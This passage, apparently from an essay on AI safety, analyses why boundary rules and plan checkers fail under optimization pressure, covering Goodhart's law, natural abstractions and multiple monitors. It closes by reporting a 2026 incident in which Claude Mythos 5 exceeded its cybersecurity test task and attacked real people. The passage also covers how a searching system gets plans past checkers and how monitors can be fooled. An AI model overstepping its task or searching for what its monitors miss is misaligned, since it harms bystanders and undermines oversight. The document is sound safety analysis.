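2. Reference: the rule refers to that representation and not to a stand-in, such as a pressure sensor on the robot's bumper.
3. Motivation: the rule affects which plan the robot chooses.
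4. Accuracy: the representation stays accurate in the situations that the robot's own actions create.

If the rule refers only to the bumper, the robot may learn to nudge people aside with its lid. If its training rewarded speed much more than obedience, it may push people it has correctly identified. If an unlit underpass is quicker, the robot may spend much of its day there, where it misclassifies people in dark coats as bags of rubbish. This error was rare on the streets where its designers tested it. A robot that met all four conditions could still do harm without crossing a boundary.

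Convergence is direct evidence only about what observers represent. The experiments with infants, chicks and neural networks tested which boundaries observers find, not whether finding a boundary restrains them. If nearly all capable observers converge on the outline of a person, designers can expect a capable system to have that outline somewhere in its model. They still have to connect the rule to that outline, make the rule affect the system's choices, and keep the outline accurate when the system does something new.

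### One miss in a thousand

Suppose a program checks the robot's plans and rejects any that would push someone. It catches 999 of every 1,000 such plans. If the robot only plans a push by accident, the program will almost always catch it. But if the robot searches through 10,000 plans that would push someone, it will find about ten that pass. If the misses are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and the robot has an even chance of finding one within 693 plans.

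Halving the checker's miss rate doubles the expected length of the search. If the checker misses one bad plan in a million, a robot has to try about 693,000 for an even chance of getting one through, which is a lot for a person but may not be for a computer. These figures assume a blind search. A robot that learned from each rejection could need far fewer attempts.

The danger depends on both the checker's error rate and what the robot gains by pushing people. Suppose the robot also considers 10,000 plans that push nobody. After the check, it has 10,000 harmless plans and about ten harmful ones to choose from. If pushing people has no advantage, the highest-scoring plan will be harmful about one time in a thousand. If every plan that pushes people delivers the parcels faster than any harmless plan, the robot will choose a harmful plan almost every time, even with the same checker.

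Testing the checker on random examples wouldn't reveal this. If it rejected all of 3,000 randomly chosen violating plans, its designers could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than one in 1,000, but a miss rate just under that would still let a long search succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a measure under the selection pressure it will have to guide. For a boundary rule, that would mean having people or other AI systems search hard for violations that the checker misses.

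### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A boundary detector measures whether a plan would harm someone, and a rule that requires plans to pass the detector turns this measure into a target.

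*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind the law. All four could affect the robot.

| Mechanism | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is imperfect, so the best scores are partly due to error | The plans with the least predicted contact include many for which the robot underestimated it |
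| Extremal | Strong selection leads to unusual situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal | The robot moves its route to the unlit underpass |
| Causal | The measure usually goes with the goal, but changing one doesn't change the other | The robot gets fewer complaints by working where nobody can complain |
| Adversarial | The system manipulates the measure | The robot covers its own bumper sensor |

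According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because a measure can work well under weak optimization and then fail suddenly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in the training of AI models. Strong optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, and the evaluator gives these outputs high scores for superficial features. Adversarial failures require a more capable optimizer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats them as unlikely in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate their measure, and notes that its results might not hold for stronger models.

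A measure can fail even if nobody is trying to fool it. Adversarial images make a classifier output "toaster" where people see an apple, but *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that the classifier and people also disagree if someone optimizes a picture to look as much like an apple as possible. Similarly, a robot that tried to be as far as possible from pushing anyone, according to its detector, might act in a way that no person would call careful.

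Goodhart's law has exceptions, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model in which

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the thing we care about, *M* is the measure and *ξ* is the error. To represent optimization, one keeps only the cases in which *M* exceeds some threshold *m*, and then raises the threshold. The result depends on how common very large errors are.

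Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to errors that depend on the goal. Suppose first that *G* and *ξ* are unrelated and follow normal distributions, with variances *a* and *b*, and that *a* is larger. For high thresholds,

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* × *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the goal's variance is twice the error's, about two-thirds of the measured improvement is real. Optimizing the measure therefore still helps, although the measure becomes less and less useful for telling the best cases apart, a situation Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

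In another of their examples, very large errors are much more common than very large values of *G*, and they tend to occur when *G* is small. The average value of *G* is 1 over all cases, but with one choice of parameters it falls to about 0.0025 where *M* exceeds 20 and about 0.0006 where *M* exceeds 40, so selecting harder for a good score makes the real outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these examples, in which optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as very large errors become more common relative to very large real values.

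A boundary detector whose errors were always small would be close to the benign case. A detector based on an image classifier is probably closer to the harmful one, because adversarial images show that classifiers can be enormously wrong about a few inputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi also note that their model includes no one trying to defeat the measure, so even the benign result wouldn't guarantee safety against an adversarial optimizer.

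The form of the rule may matter too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes, however the system brings them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any such objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over. In their model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces something useful.

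davidad's "night watchman", which would score the world by how badly off its worst-off citizen is, has an objective of this kind. A rule against pushing people judges the robot's actions directly, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This is a reason to prefer prohibitions to scores, but not a proof that prohibitions are safe. A system with some other goal could still search for pushes that the prohibition fails to count.

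### Errors hidden in an average

The theorems about natural latents have a related limitation, because they measure error as an average over the situations that both observers expect. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of two batches of coin flips, nearly all of the 0.058-bit average error comes from the roughly 6 percent of coins that are close to fair. For those coins the uncertainty is about one bit, so the second batch gives almost no information about which side came up more often in the first.

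Someone who picked coins at random would rarely notice the problem, but someone who profited whenever the two batches disagreed would pick a fair coin every time. The average uncertainty would then rise from 0.058 bits to about one bit. The theorem would still be true, but we would have to calculate its guarantee from the larger figure.

If the average error is *ε* bits, the error in situations that have probability *p* can be as large as *ε*/*p*. Suppose a robot's concept of a person matches ours to within 0.001 bits on average. In situations that come up one time in a thousand, the mismatch could be a whole bit, enough to make it completely uncertain whether something counts as a person. If the robot's own actions make those situations common, close agreement beforehand gives little protection. To get a useful guarantee, the designers would need to know how large the error will be in the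 world the robot brings about, and that world is hard to predict if the robot is better at planning than they are.

### No nearby concept to slide to

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that a system couldn't easily distort its concept of a person. If natural abstractions are discrete, as Wentworth argues, no equally good concept lies close to ours. A concept of a person that left out the left elbow would make the system worse at predicting how people move, which would hurt its performance in every task that involved people, not just the one where the elbow was in the way. If good concepts instead formed a continuum, the system could move in small steps from our concept to one that left out whichever part was in its way, and each step might look harmless.

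This is a good argument against gradual drift, for example when a company retrains a system many times. But it works against an optimizer only if the rule uses the natural concept itself and not a detector trained to imitate it. There may be no useful concept between an apple and a toaster, but an adversarial image can still move a classifier from one answer to the other, because the gap between the concepts doesn't remove the classifier's errors.

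Discrete concepts can also apply to cases that vary continuously. Contact with a person can have any degree of force, from brushing past them to knocking them over. A robot that agrees with us completely about where people end could still look for the hardest shove that a rule counts as a brush. When two boundaries are both good abstractions, a system can also switch to whichever one benefits it. If it gains by taking someone's walking stick, it can draw the boundary at the skin and treat the stick as part of the surroundings.

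A further objection is that a system may use a concept that takes less computation than the natural one. Defenders reply that natural abstractions give accurate results with little computation, so a capable system will normally use them. But accuracy benefits the system only as much as the avoided errors would have lowered its score. Suppose the robot can treat every upright moving shape as a person, or spend one more unit of computation per decision to track people properly. The simpler concept goes wrong once in 1,000 decisions, usually because someone is sitting on the ground. If each error lowers the robot's score by 100 units, the better concept isn't worth using because it saves only 0.1 units per decision, but if each error lowers the score by 10,000 units, it saves ten units per decision and is worth using.

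These figures measure the robot's loss, not the injured person's. The designers can bring the two losses closer by penalizing errors more heavily, but only for errors they detect. The objection is weaker for a system that uses its concept of a person in thousands of different tasks, because a crude concept would fail in more of them. Even that system might keep both concepts and use the crude one when short of time.

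### Witnesses

Shared boundaries may be more useful for detecting violations than for preventing a system from aiming to commit them. If people, other AI systems and courts draw the same boundary around a person, they can recognize when something has crossed it, even if they disagree about most moral questions. Similarly, a householder doesn't rely on burglars to respect doors, because neighbours and police can also recognize a break-in.

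Several observers can be much harder to fool than one, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose three programs check the robot's plans, each misses one violating plan in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. All three will miss the same plan only once in a billion, so only about one in 100,000 searches through 10,000 violating plans would find one that passes. But if all three make the same errors, about ten of the 10,000 plans will pass, as with a single checker.

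We can't tell from convergence alone which of these cases applies. Observers that learned a boundary from the same photographs may have learned the same mistakes. The strongest evidence comes from observers that agree about people while using different senses, data and methods, so that whatever hides a person from one of them doesn't hide the person from the others. We should expect to find such observers if the boundary of a person is a natural abstraction, but not if observers merely converge on it.

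Witnesses also have to see a violation early enough to act on it. If the system can observe them, it can search for plans that all of them would miss. Even if they recognize a violation, they can't protect anyone unless they have some power over the system.

### Pointing at the concept itself

Designers might avoid some of these problems by finding the concept of a person inside the robot's own model of the world and writing the rule in terms of that concept, instead of building a separate detector. The robot would then use the same representation to steer around people and to obey the rule, so corrupting it would also make the robot worse at steering.

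A natural boundary could also reduce the amount of information a rule needs. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to specify a safe objective. Their proof assumes that the objective depends on the environment only through what the designers want. A rule that pointed to a concept the system had learned from its environment would break this assumption. If the boundary of a person is natural, a short pointer to it might replace an extremely long description.

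The designers would first have to find the right concept, and a probe that responds to people might have found one that also covers shop mannequins. They would then have to keep track of the concept, since further training could move, split or replace it. The rule would also have to apply to what the system predicts will happen to people, not to what it predicts its cameras will show, because otherwise the robot could satisfy the rule by turning its cameras away.

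If training rewards the robot whenever its concept of a person stays inactive, it will tend to produce a robot whose concept stays inactive even near people. Goodhart's law would apply to the concept as it does to any other detector used as a target. The designers would therefore need a way to make the robot avoid people without rewarding it for failing to notice them. Even then, the rule would work only if it governed the robot's choices.

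### Judging and acting

A model's conduct can differ greatly from its judgement, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring the cybersecurity skills of several models when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model had internet access, its usual cyber safeguards were off, and it went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs.

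Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model about the situation with about four additions in its notes, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16.

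The model could evidently work out that its target was a real person, but this ability did not restrain it. It may have made the judgement but given it too little weight against finishing the task, which would be a failure of motivation. Or it may never have made the judgement while it was working. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested carried out many of their attacks without explicitly reasoning about real-world harm.

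The task may also have distorted the model's picture of the world. Mythos 5 often concluded that its target was simulated. The researchers considered many of its reasons invalid, and every invalid reason they found favoured that conclusion. They suggest that the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it complete the task. If so, the representation failed when an error would help the model most, as it would for an adversarial optimizer, though the model need not have been trying to deceive anyone.

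When the researchers also explicitly told the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. It responded much more reliably to a prohibition than to information from which it could have inferred the prohibition. This is a problem for boundary proposals, which would have a system apply one general rule to people nobody has listed in advance.

The incident also shows a weakness in relying on witnesses. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of who is real can make the same mistakes as that system.

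This evidence comes from simulated cybersecurity exercises, and much of it depends on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. Other companies' models showed similar gaps between judgement and conduct, though the size of the gap depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. Newer Claude models attacked less, and one of them, Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all in the replays. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become more restrained or only better at recognizing a test.
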